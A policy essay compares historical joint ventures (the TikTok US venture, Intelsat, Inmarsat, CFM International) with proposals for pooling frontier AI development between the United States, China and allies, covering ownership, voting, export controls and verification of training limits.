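The 2026 TikTok venture reversed the usual arrangement, since the technology was Chinese, the market was American, and Washington insisted on local owners. An April 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores, and it limited owners from China to less than 20%. Beijing also had a veto, because it had put recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020. This meant it could block a sale in advance rather than having to undo one later, as it did with Manus.

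Both governments eventually agreed, and the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on January 22, 2026. TikTok had told its staff a month earlier how the partners would divide the shares.

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software and cloud company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also invests in American AI labs | 15% |
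| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Americans hold most of the seven board seats in TikTok's American joint venture, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has one. The venture is responsible for American users' data, moderating what they post and the security of the software. ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and online shopping.

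It is harder to tell who controls the algorithm that chooses the videos each person sees. ByteDance still owns the technology and licenses it to the venture. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data, tests it and keeps it in Oracle's data centres. It can therefore change what the algorithm recommends, and Oracle can look for hidden instructions in the code. But the companies announced the deal without publishing the licence, so outsiders can't tell how well the venture could develop the algorithm if ByteDance stopped helping. ByteDance's influence probably depends more on that licence than on its 19.9% stake.

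A joint AI lab could face the same question. If an American lab kept ownership of its training methods and licensed them to the pool, China could have half the votes and still depend on the Americans for the next model.

### What would change with an AI lab

Car makers shared technology because they expected to be paid for it. General Motors sold over 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe, according to Prescott. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing has no sales to threaten, and it is unlikely to open its market to foreign chatbots it cannot censor. The main benefit Goldstein and Salib expect from a joint lab is a lower risk of war. Anthropic's shareholders would enjoy that benefit whether or not their company joined, so they would have reason to let another lab make the sacrifice.

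A merger would also hurt labs that were not part of it. If Anthropic merged with DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google would face a much stronger Chinese competitor without getting anything in return. Choi and Shin describe this problem, and a government that wanted the merger might have to compensate Anthropic's rivals as well as its owners. Their finding about timing probably applies too. The leader loses less by sharing when the gap is small, which is also when the laggard gains least.

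The territorial limit that made the car deals acceptable would be very hard to copy for AI. General Motors could keep SAIC from selling Buicks in Ohio because customs officers can stop cars and American courts enforce American patents. A Chinese partner that had a model's weights could run it on servers anywhere and offer it online in countries where American labs also sell. The partners could agree on separate territories, but neither could easily enforce the agreement.

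The Chinese partner would receive the weights within hours, while Chinese car makers took more than ten years to pick up a tenth of their partners' strengths. But having the weights is more like having a finished Buick than knowing how to design one. Researchers would still have to learn from each other how to train the next model, and if the car industry is any guide, much of that knowledge would move with people. A lab that lasted only two years might leave China with an excellent but ageing model and modestly better skills. AMD's partner was in roughly this position after 2019, and it still built a large business on one generation of designs.

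Partners may also share less if they expect the relationship to end soon. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical study that uses China's car industry as an example, finds that partners who care more about future profits can sustain more sharing. It also notes that some foreign companies were reluctant to hand over everything. Car makers could expect decades of sales, whereas an AI lab that thought it was a year or two from a decisive lead would lose much less by holding back its best ideas, regardless of who owned the lab.

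Beijing wanted its car makers to become independent competitors, but Howell's result was that their income from the ventures made them less eager to compete. The organisers of a joint lab would want that effect. If OpenAI's investors received half of the lab's profits, they would have less reason to finance a rival. The effect works only on owners who care about profit, so it would do little to restrain a government that wanted a secret lab for military reasons.

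The disputes over control apply most directly to AI labs, because they did not depend on what the companies made. Wu had the company seal, Zong had the loyalty of the staff and distributors, and a majority of the shares was not enough to remove either man. In a joint AI lab, the equivalents would be the passwords to the computing clusters, the keys that decrypt the weights and the loyalty of the senior engineers. Half the votes would be of little use to the American or Chinese partner if the other's manager could lock it out of the data centre.

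In most of these ventures, one state could settle disputes between the partners. Officials in Shenzhen eventually registered Arm China's new representative, and arbitrators in Hangzhou decided who owned the Wahaha brand. A joint lab would need a tribunal that both governments accepted, and even then either government could act on its own, as Washington did with AMD. TikTok is the closest precedent because both governments had to consent. After the American law passed, the two governments took almost two years to agree on a deal for a video app in which ByteDance kept a minority stake.

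None of these ventures joined partners that needed each other's technology equally. Partners that do can get along for decades even with different kinds of owners, as General Electric and a French state-owned company did in the jet-engine maker CFM International. The Chinese ventures are therefore a better guide to a merger between a clear leader and a laggard than to one between near equals.

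## Ventures that joined private and state-owned partners

In 1964 a publicly traded American company became the largest owner of Intelsat, a satellite network that carried international phone calls and television. Intelsat's other owners included the state telephone monopolies of Britain, France and West Germany. The American company later became a partner of the Soviet state in Inmarsat, a sister organisation for ships. The jet-engine maker CFM International, half American and half French, has lasted for decades, although its two parents had very different owners.

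### Two agreements instead of one

In the 1960s, a government department or state company ran the telephones in most countries. In the United States, private companies ran them, and Congress created another private company for satellites, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Its history, COMSAT (1978), describes it as a privately owned corporation with a mandate from Congress. The public bought half of its shares, and telephone companies bought the other half. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors.

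Intelsat's founders joined these unlike bodies through two agreements. Governments signed the first, which set out Intelsat's purpose and the duties of states. Each government then either signed the second itself or designated a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. The signatories of the second agreement supplied the money, held the shares and voted on business decisions. Each country's law determined how far the government could direct the body it had designated. This arrangement meant that the United States did not have to buy Comsat and other countries did not have to privatise their telephone services.

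An entity could also change owners without a new treaty. Britain sold just over half of British Telecom to private investors in 1984, and the company remained the British signatory.

Designating Anthropic would be harder than designating Comsat was. Congress wrote Comsat's duties into law before the company had any shareholders, so investors knew what they were buying. Among existing companies, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, lost the most. It had launched its own experimental satellite in 1962 and wanted a large role in owning the new network. The law instead gave international satellite links to Comsat, and AT&T became Comsat's largest shareholder, with about 29%. But like the seabed miners, AT&T was giving up a business that had not yet earned anything.

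### How the American majority fell

The first agreements were provisional and gave Comsat 61% of Intelsat, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, according to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965). The other 15 signatories shared the remaining 18.4%. Votes were proportional to these shares, and most important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat had. At the start, Comsat could block any proposal, but it needed support from other members, such as Britain and France together, to pass one.

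New members diluted everyone's quota in proportion, but the agreement reserved only 17% for them. Comsat's share therefore could not fall below 50.6%.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), ended the guaranteed majority when it took effect in February 1973. After that, each signatory's share of the investment matched its share of the satellites' use. Votes on the board of governors mostly followed these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. As other countries made more calls, Comsat's share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

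The board could pass an important proposal if it had the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. Comsat, with 40% of the votes, could always block the first route, but it needed three other governors to join it in blocking the second.

Governments also met in an assembly, where each had one vote. The assembly decided on treaty amendments and could expel a state that broke the rules, but on most business matters it could only advise. Intelsat thus used two measures of equality, giving states equal votes and owners votes based on how much they used the system.

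Washington had a practical reason to accept this. Comsat could not sell international calls without foreign ground stations and telephone networks, and the state monopolies owned most of those. American AI labs can train and sell a model without any Chinese partner, so Washington has less reason to give up a majority.

An AI pool could still allocate votes by use if members paid for what they used. Otherwise a government could win votes by running millions of pointless queries. But the country with the most paying customers, probably the United States, would get the most votes. Intelsat's treaty aimed for a board of about 20, and its override by all governors except three would be meaningless in a pool of three members.

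### Comsat's double role

Comsat also managed Intelsat under the provisional agreements. It planned the network and bought the satellites. The *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) record that it signed the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites on Intelsat's behalf. Other members objected that the company that cast the United States' vote also recommended suppliers. Most of the money went to American manufacturers, who had the most experience. European governments wanted an independent manager and some of the work for their own industries.

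Talks on the permanent treaty began in February 1969 and took more than two years. The governments agreed that Comsat could stay on as a contractor for six years after the treaty took effect, and would be paid its costs plus a fixed fee. A secretary general could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them or supervise the company. An independent director general had to take over by the end of 1976, and Comsat's contract would end in February 1979.

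If an AI pool hired Anthropic to train its models, Anthropic would have the same double role. The other partners might accept this at first because few other labs could do the job. But a handover that took six years would span several generations of models, and by then the pool might depend on Anthropic's methods.

China joined Intelsat in August 1977, while Comsat was still the contractor and more than a year before China and the United States had diplomatic relations. Taiwan had left the previous December after giving three months' notice. A communist government was evidently willing to join a Washington-based organisation whose largest owner was a private American company. But China was buying access to a telephone network, and it kept control of its own ground stations.

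### Comsat and the Soviet merchant fleet

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and set up a rival, Intersputnik. But it had one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and its ships needed reliable communications far from land. In September 1976, governments meeting in London agreed on a maritime network through the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976), which has an official Russian text.

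Inmarsat used the same pair of agreements. The United States designated Comsat, and the Soviet Union designated Morsviazsputnik, a state body under its merchant marine ministry. When Inmarsat was set up in 1979, Comsat held about 23% of the shares, Morsviazsputnik about 14% and the British signatory about 10%.

Each partner's share then depended on how much its country used the system. The *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* credited half of the traffic to the ship's country and half to the country on land. If a Soviet trawler called an office in New York, Morsviazsputnik and Comsat would each get credit for half of the charge.

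Important decisions needed the support of a majority of Inmarsat's council members, who together had to hold at least two-thirds of the votes. Comsat and Morsviazsputnik had 37% between them, enough to block a decision, though neither could block one alone.

The harder issue was how far a government should answer for its entity. The Soviet government backed Morsviazsputnik, but the US government did not want to guarantee a private company's debts. Under the convention, published on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, a state is not liable for its entity's obligations under the second agreement, but it must keep the entity from acting in a way that breaches the state's own treaty obligations.

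A similar clause would suit an AI pool. Washington would not have to pay if Anthropic failed to deliver the chips it had promised, but it would have to stop Anthropic from secretly training a rival model. To do that, it would need a law like the American one on Inmarsat, which let the government instruct Comsat. No comparable law covers the AI labs.

Under Inmarsat's rules, if two owners, such as Comsat and Morsviazsputnik, could not settle a disagreement within a year, either could take it to binding arbitration. A dispute between two governments went to arbitration only if both agreed. Intelsat's treaty required arbitration of legal disputes between governments too. Inmarsat's softer rule made it easier for the two superpowers to join, but it would be a weak protection in an AI pool, where the most serious disputes would be between governments.

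Inmarsat began service in February 1982, about a month after President Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union over the crackdown in Poland. Comsat and Morsviazsputnik remained partners until the Cold War ended. It helped that both countries wanted their ships to be able to call for rescue, and that neither lost anything if the other's ships could do the same.

### A jet engine with a locked room

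In 1970 the managers of Snecma, a French engine maker, proposed building an airliner engine with General Electric (GE). Snecma was 85% state-owned, according to the National Academies' *Competitive Assessment of Technology*. The two companies had no treaty organisation above them.

GE wanted to use the core of the F101 engine it was developing for the American B-1 bomber. The core is the hottest and most demanding part of a jet engine, where a compressor squeezes the air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and a turbine drives the compressor. In 1972 the Nixon administration refused to license the core for export. According to Kennedy (2019), in *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, a GE history of the partnership, the government objected that France would receive critical technology, developed with American public money, years before the B-1 entered service.

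GE then offered a compromise. It would send the core to France about a year later than planned, take charge of fitting the engine together and do the most sensitive tests in the United States. It would also pay the government $20,000 for each engine. The White House aide Peter Flanigan presented the choice to Nixon in his 1973 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs*.

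The new engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and Flanigan doubted that GE would pay for it alone. If GE stayed out, the French might form an all-European group. The Pentagon still preferred to refuse the licence. It also wanted about $100 million in compensation, half of it before any sales, while GE's offer would bring in about $80 million over time.

President Pompidou of France pressed the matter, and he and Nixon settled it at a summit in Iceland in May 1973. Nixon accepted GE's terms on condition that France sign an agreement to protect the technology and promise not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. Snecma could not have made the promise about tariffs, so the governments had to take part even though the partners were companies.

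GE and Snecma set up CFM International in 1974, and each owned half. GE made the core, and Snecma made the fan and the low-pressure parts around it. For the engines that Snecma assembled in France, GE shipped finished cores to a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. GE's employees attached Snecma's parts to the core there, and the engine left the room complete. Snecma's engineers could measure how the core performed without seeing how GE had built it.

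The partners split the revenue equally, but each paid its own costs and kept its own profits. They therefore did not have to merge their staff and shareholders or agree on what each company was worth, as Anthropic and DeepSeek would have to.

CFM sold no engines for its first five years and nearly closed. By 2019 it had delivered or taken orders for nearly 35,000. France began selling Snecma shares to the public in 2004, and the state now owns about a tenth of the company's successor, Safran. In 2008 the partners extended the venture to 2040 on the same 50-50 terms. The partnership worked first with a state-owned French partner and then with a mostly private one.

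Like AMD's Chinese ventures, CFM is still subject to American export controls. In 2020 the US government considered stopping sales of CFM's newer LEAP engine to the Chinese aircraft maker Comac but issued a licence, according to Forecast International's *US Gives Green Light for LEAP Engine Export to China* (2020). In 2025 it suspended those sales for several weeks during a trade dispute, as FLYING's *U.S. Blocks Sale of CFM Aircraft Engine to China* reported.

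### What made the partnerships work

| | Intelsat | Inmarsat | CFM International |
|---|---|---|---|
| State guarantee | A state must replace an entity that leaves, or leave too | A state must keep its entity within the treaty but does not owe its debts | France gave assurances on security and tariffs |
| Division of work | Comsat managed the network until 1979 | Inmarsat ran the satellite network; members ran stations on land | GE made the core, Snecma most of the rest |
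| Protection of secrets | Military satellites stayed outside | Military satellites stayed outside | GE sealed the core |
| Exit | Three months' notice, plus a share of existing commitments | Written notice; the state had to find a new entity or leave | A long fixed term, now to 2040 |

The two satellite organisations needed a state guarantee because they had dozens of members, and if one entity failed to pay, the others could have had to cover its share. Intelsat automatically suspended an entity whose payment was three months late. CFM had only two partners, and each could see at once if the other stopped delivering. An AI pool might also have few members, but a member withholding its best research would be much harder to detect than one withholding turbine blades.

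CFM's division of work is the most useful precedent for partners who distrust each other. CFM's partners, like the members of the ITER fusion project, contributed parts without having to merge. An AI model does not divide as neatly as a jet engine does into a core and a fan. One partner could supply chips and another the training methods, but they would have to work closely together during training, when secrets would be most exposed.

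Intelsat's exit terms suited physical equipment, because a country that left could not take a satellite with it. In an AI pool, three months' notice would give a departing country time to take a copy of the weights, the pool's most valuable asset. A long commitment like CFM's would be safer, if the partners could enforce it.

Intelsat and Inmarsat eventually gave up the arrangement. Inmarsat became a private company in 1999, and Intelsat transferred its satellites to one in 2001. Governments kept small treaty bodies to make sure the new companies met their public obligations. In 2025 the Intelsat body, ITSO, was still reviewing its relationship with the company (*Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5*, 2025). Governments that want lasting control over an AI pool would have to keep more than a contract with the owner of the chips.

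William MacAskill uses Intelsat as his model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but the partners in these ventures largely remained free to work independently. Intelsat's members could build separate satellite systems if they first consulted the organisation, which could only make recommendations, and they did not have to consult it about purely military satellites. GE and Snecma both kept making fighter engines. AT&T came closest to being an exception, but an American law ended its satellite plans before Intelsat existed. These cases are therefore good evidence that unlike owners can share a project, but they are little help to a government that wants to absorb its leading lab.

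The sceptic could add that nobody expected telephone satellites to decide a war. The bomber engine is the closest counterexample, because the Pentagon considered its core sensitive enough to oppose the export, and the partners still found a way to use it in a joint product. But France was an American ally with its own nuclear weapons and fighter engines, so neither government thought the core would give it power over the other.

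A sealed model would also defeat much of the purpose of a US-China lab. Snecma wanted an engine it could sell, and it could test whether the engine worked. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, China would join to be sure that the United States had nothing better. If the Americans kept the weights in a locked data centre, Chinese officials could use the model but could not tell whether the Americans were running a stronger one elsewhere.

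## Designs for pooling without matching ownership

Intelsat and CFM brought together different kinds of owners without requiring them to adopt the same form of ownership. Most designs for sharing frontier AI would not require this either. They would place a new project above the labs, sell shares in the labs, or leave out the countries whose labs are hardest to combine.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

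In January 2026 William MacAskill published a work-in-progress plan with Forethought, a research group in Oxford. He proposed an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Votes would follow equity, though only countries could vote.

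| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including countries and companies | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it trains no frontier models without permission and does not attack the members.

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the founders' agreement. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of those, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then release a model's weights without anyone else's consent, so the founders' agreement is the only reliable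 check on the United States.

The American labs would keep their owners. A lab that won the contract would run training perhaps three to ten times larger than it could otherwise afford, but the organisation would own the resulting models. Labs without the contract would lose their frontier business, because members would ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless they had special approval. Belfield estimates that this limit is about 50 times what GPT-4 needed.

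China could join but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes Washington would not accept that. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for Beijing to join. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision alone. DeepSeek's owners would keep their company but give up frontier training. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, so Anthropic would qualify but DeepSeek and Mistral would not.

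The founders would include Germany and the Netherlands but not France, where Mistral is based. The EU could buy in later, paying partly in computing time because the draft allows contributions in kind.

MacAskill also worries that Washington might seize the project once it had built AGI. He would put half the computing power outside the United States and give every founder access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. China has the most reason to fear an American takeover, but it would have none of these protections.

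### Bostrom's open investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that labs remain companies and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them, without creating an international organisation. Governments would regulate the labs but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom argues that company law is older and better tested than any new treaty body, and that powerful investors in many countries would defend the labs against seizure.

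Chinese state funds could buy shares in American labs. Bostrom would encourage rival powers to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. At Anthropic's first-day value, a 20% stake would cost about $350 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek was worth in October. But US officials can block a foreign purchase of a large minority stake or limit the buyer's voting rights, and Bostrom accepts that some countries would need special waivers.

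The shares might also carry little voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each and class C shares have 1,000. Class C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the rest, the class C holders would have 91% of the votes. A Chinese fund with 20% of the company, all in class A, would have less than 2% of the votes.

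Bostrom thinks any capable country could host such a company, but he does not ask China to open its labs in return. Foreigners can already buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong. But DeepSeek gives most outside investors no votes, and American investors need Beijing's clearance. A fair exchange would therefore require new rules in both countries.

This design requires the least of existing owners, but it also pools the least. Shareholders receive profits but no model weights or guaranteed computing power, and the US government could still stop the company from selling its best model to China. Bostrom concedes that China might continue its own projects even if it owned many American shares. He expects the investment to make those projects less urgent only "at the margins".

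He does suggest one protection that would give Beijing more than a dividend. Several countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. With a key, China could join others in shutting down the data centres if Washington broke its promises to shareholders.

### Pools without China, or without either giant

Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", countries with good researchers but too little computing power to compete alone, to build a frontier lab without the United States or China. They argue that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so partners can split that cost while each country pays for its own use. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that the method has significant limitations. One such run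 would cost about 37 times what the private partners in Europe's EFAI lab will provide in a year.

Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could grow with their contributions. Mistral could license data to the project without changing owners. The bridge powers would not have to combine American and Chinese owners, but they would have no frontier lab to start from. They would also depend on Washington because computing power in practice means American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge.

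Belfield's allied partnership would include the American labs but not China. He models it on the F-35 programme, which has three tiers of allies. An ally's tier reflects how much it pays, and affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Labs would join as business partners and keep earning profits, so Washington would not have to buy them. Europe could contribute money and its position in the chip supply chain, but would have little say.

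Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He also gives reasons labs might dislike the arrangement. Protecting the weights from foreign spies could require security clearances, travel restrictions and windowless offices, which he expects to make recruitment harder.

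### Contributions without a merger

Rival labs could also cooperate on particular projects while remaining separate companies. For example, Anthropic and DeepSeek might each lend 20 researchers and license one model to a small joint institute, and the EU might provide computing time. Anthropic's board could probably approve this as an ordinary contract, without a shareholder vote. DeepSeek would need Beijing's permission to send its researchers.

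Licensing the use of a model on its owner's servers would be easier than transferring the weights. The US Commerce Department has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In November 2026 the department also removed a special export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Labs still can't assume they are free to share weights. The department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, even though it had said in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the category.

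Partners could easily check that the researchers had arrived and that the licensed models worked, but not whether each lab had kept its best people and model at home. This arrangement would therefore build working relationships but would not end the race.

### Matched restraint

Governments could instead impose the same limit on training in every country and leave the labs' ownership unchanged. They would not have to value the labs, divide votes or persuade Anthropic's founders to share a company with Liang Wenfeng. The US would have to pass a law, and the Chinese government would have to issue an order. The EU could legislate for companies, but its member states would be responsible for limiting their own military projects.

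Belfield describes several ways to enforce such a limit. An auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was calculating. Engineers could also design chips that start a very large run only after every party has approved it. Neither method would detect chips the auditor did not know about.

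The limit's effect on each side would depend on its form. A complete halt would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have reason to object. A cap on the size of training runs would let Chinese labs catch up until they reached the cap, so Washington would have reason to object unless it feared the next models more than it valued its lead.

### What each design asks for

| Design | American labs' owners give up | Chinese labs' owners give up | European public bodies give up |
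|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Independent frontier training | Independent frontier training, if China cooperates | Money and independent frontier training |
| Open investment | Some shares and votes | Nothing, unless China opens its labs too | Money, if they buy shares |
| Bridge-power lab | Nothing | Nothing | Money and computing time |
| Allied partnership | Eventually, separate frontier projects | Nothing directly, though chips would become scarcer | Money, with little say in return |
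| Contributions without a merger | Some staff time and exclusive use of a model | Some staff time and exclusive use of a model | Computing time |
| Matched restraint | Profits from stronger models | Profits from stronger models | Plans for frontier training |

The governments' tasks differ just as much.

| Design | What governments must deliver | What partners must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Money and a ban on outside frontier training | That nobody trains above the limit in secret |
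| Open investment | Washington: waivers and a promise not to seize the labs. Beijing: permission to invest abroad | Who really owns the shares |
| Bridge-power lab | Members: money, chips and staff. Washington: continued chip exports | That members contribute what they promised |
| Allied partnership | Washington: chips, power and security. Allies: money and supplies | That nobody leaks or misuses the licensed models |
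| Contributions without a merger | Visas, exit permits and export licences | That labs send the staff and models they promised |
| Matched restraint | A binding limit in every country | That nobody trains above the limit in secret |

### The November chip rule

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. The rule took effect three days later. BIS had decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, so Chinese labs had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

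Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of processing performance, added up across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That many chips would take five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024.

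Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. It therefore treats a founder-run lab and a state-owned one the same. Similarly, under guidance from May 2026, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence to buy chips, whatever country the subsidiary is in, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

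A merged US-China lab would run into US export controls wherever it was based. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, but a Singapore lab owned equally by American and Chinese parents could hardly count on that exemption. If the lab moved to the United States, it could buy chips more easily, but its suppliers would need a licence once it gave DeepSeek more computing power than the limit allows.

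The chip export rule would obstruct the other designs less. Bostrom's American company could have Chinese shareholders, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on who owns shares in the data centre. A European lab could import chips as long as it had no large Chinese users. MacAskill's plan would conflict with the rule only if China joined, since members would have the right to buy frontier chips under his draft. Matched restraint would not require any chip exports.

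Washington could also make exceptions. In January 2026 it began to review licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, subject to testing and customer checks, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. The White House could therefore change it without Congress. Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington acts alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), so a joint project might also have to negotiate exemptions from new Chinese restrictions.

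### If every lab belonged to its state

If the US government bought all of Anthropic and the Chinese government bought all of DeepSeek, the two governments could sign agreements directly on their labs' behalf. Anthropic's founders could no longer veto a merger, and nobody would have to compensate shareholders again.

The chip rule would still apply, because DeepSeek's headquarters would still be in China. Its engineers would still need permission to travel, and Beijing might watch state employees even more closely. Beijing would still decide whether a Chinese fund could spend $350 billion on American shares, or whether an American partner could take a large stake in DeepSeek. Any of these restrictions could stop a merger of two state-owned labs, but the government that imposed it could lift it as part of the deal.

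Neither government could remove the capability gap by signing an agreement. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the best openly released models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind the best closed models on some abilities and more than six months behind more generally. Even a short lag matters if the leader expects the next few months to be decisive. An American government that owned Anthropic would still give up a lead by pooling, and it could refuse the chip licences for that reason alone.

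The gap would therefore be the hardest obstacle to overcome in a merger of state-owned labs. MacAskill deals with it by giving the United States a majority, and Belfield by leaving China out. Goldstein and Salib propose equal control, which would require the leader to give up the most.

### What a shock could change

Supporters of an international project can answer that these obstacles depend on what leaders currently believe. MacAskill wants designs ready in case "some event triggers a sudden and large change in political sentiment". If governments became convinced that AI would soon improve itself very rapidly, a country without access could expect to lose all its power and might make threats that seem absurd today. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, for example, or other countries could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American AI. Washington might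 prefer sharing control to facing that resistance.

Bostrom adds that clear evidence of an extreme risk of human extinction could lead even great powers to slow down on their own and rely on a shared project. He notes that a crisis severe enough to make a joint treaty possible might also allow simpler solutions, such as China stepping back in return for shares.

Recent events partly support this answer. Washington put the chip rule into force within three days of announcing it, and Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus with a single order. Governments that can restrict AI this quickly could also grant export licences and travel permits quickly. Company owners would probably also become more flexible, since shares in a lab are worth little after a catastrophe.

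But the effect would depend on the kind of shock. An accident that frightened both governments could make them accept the same limits. A breakthrough in one American lab would widen the gap, and Washington might see even less reason to share, while Beijing might consider sabotage. MacAskill himself thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion.

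Even with political will, reliable checks on data centres are probably years away, and frightened leaders would have to decide whether to trust each other before then. In the first weeks after a shock, they could most easily agree to pause the largest known training runs, because inspectors can find big data centres and nobody would have to settle who owned the labs. A merger would take longer, and the two governments would have to stay committed after the fear had faded.
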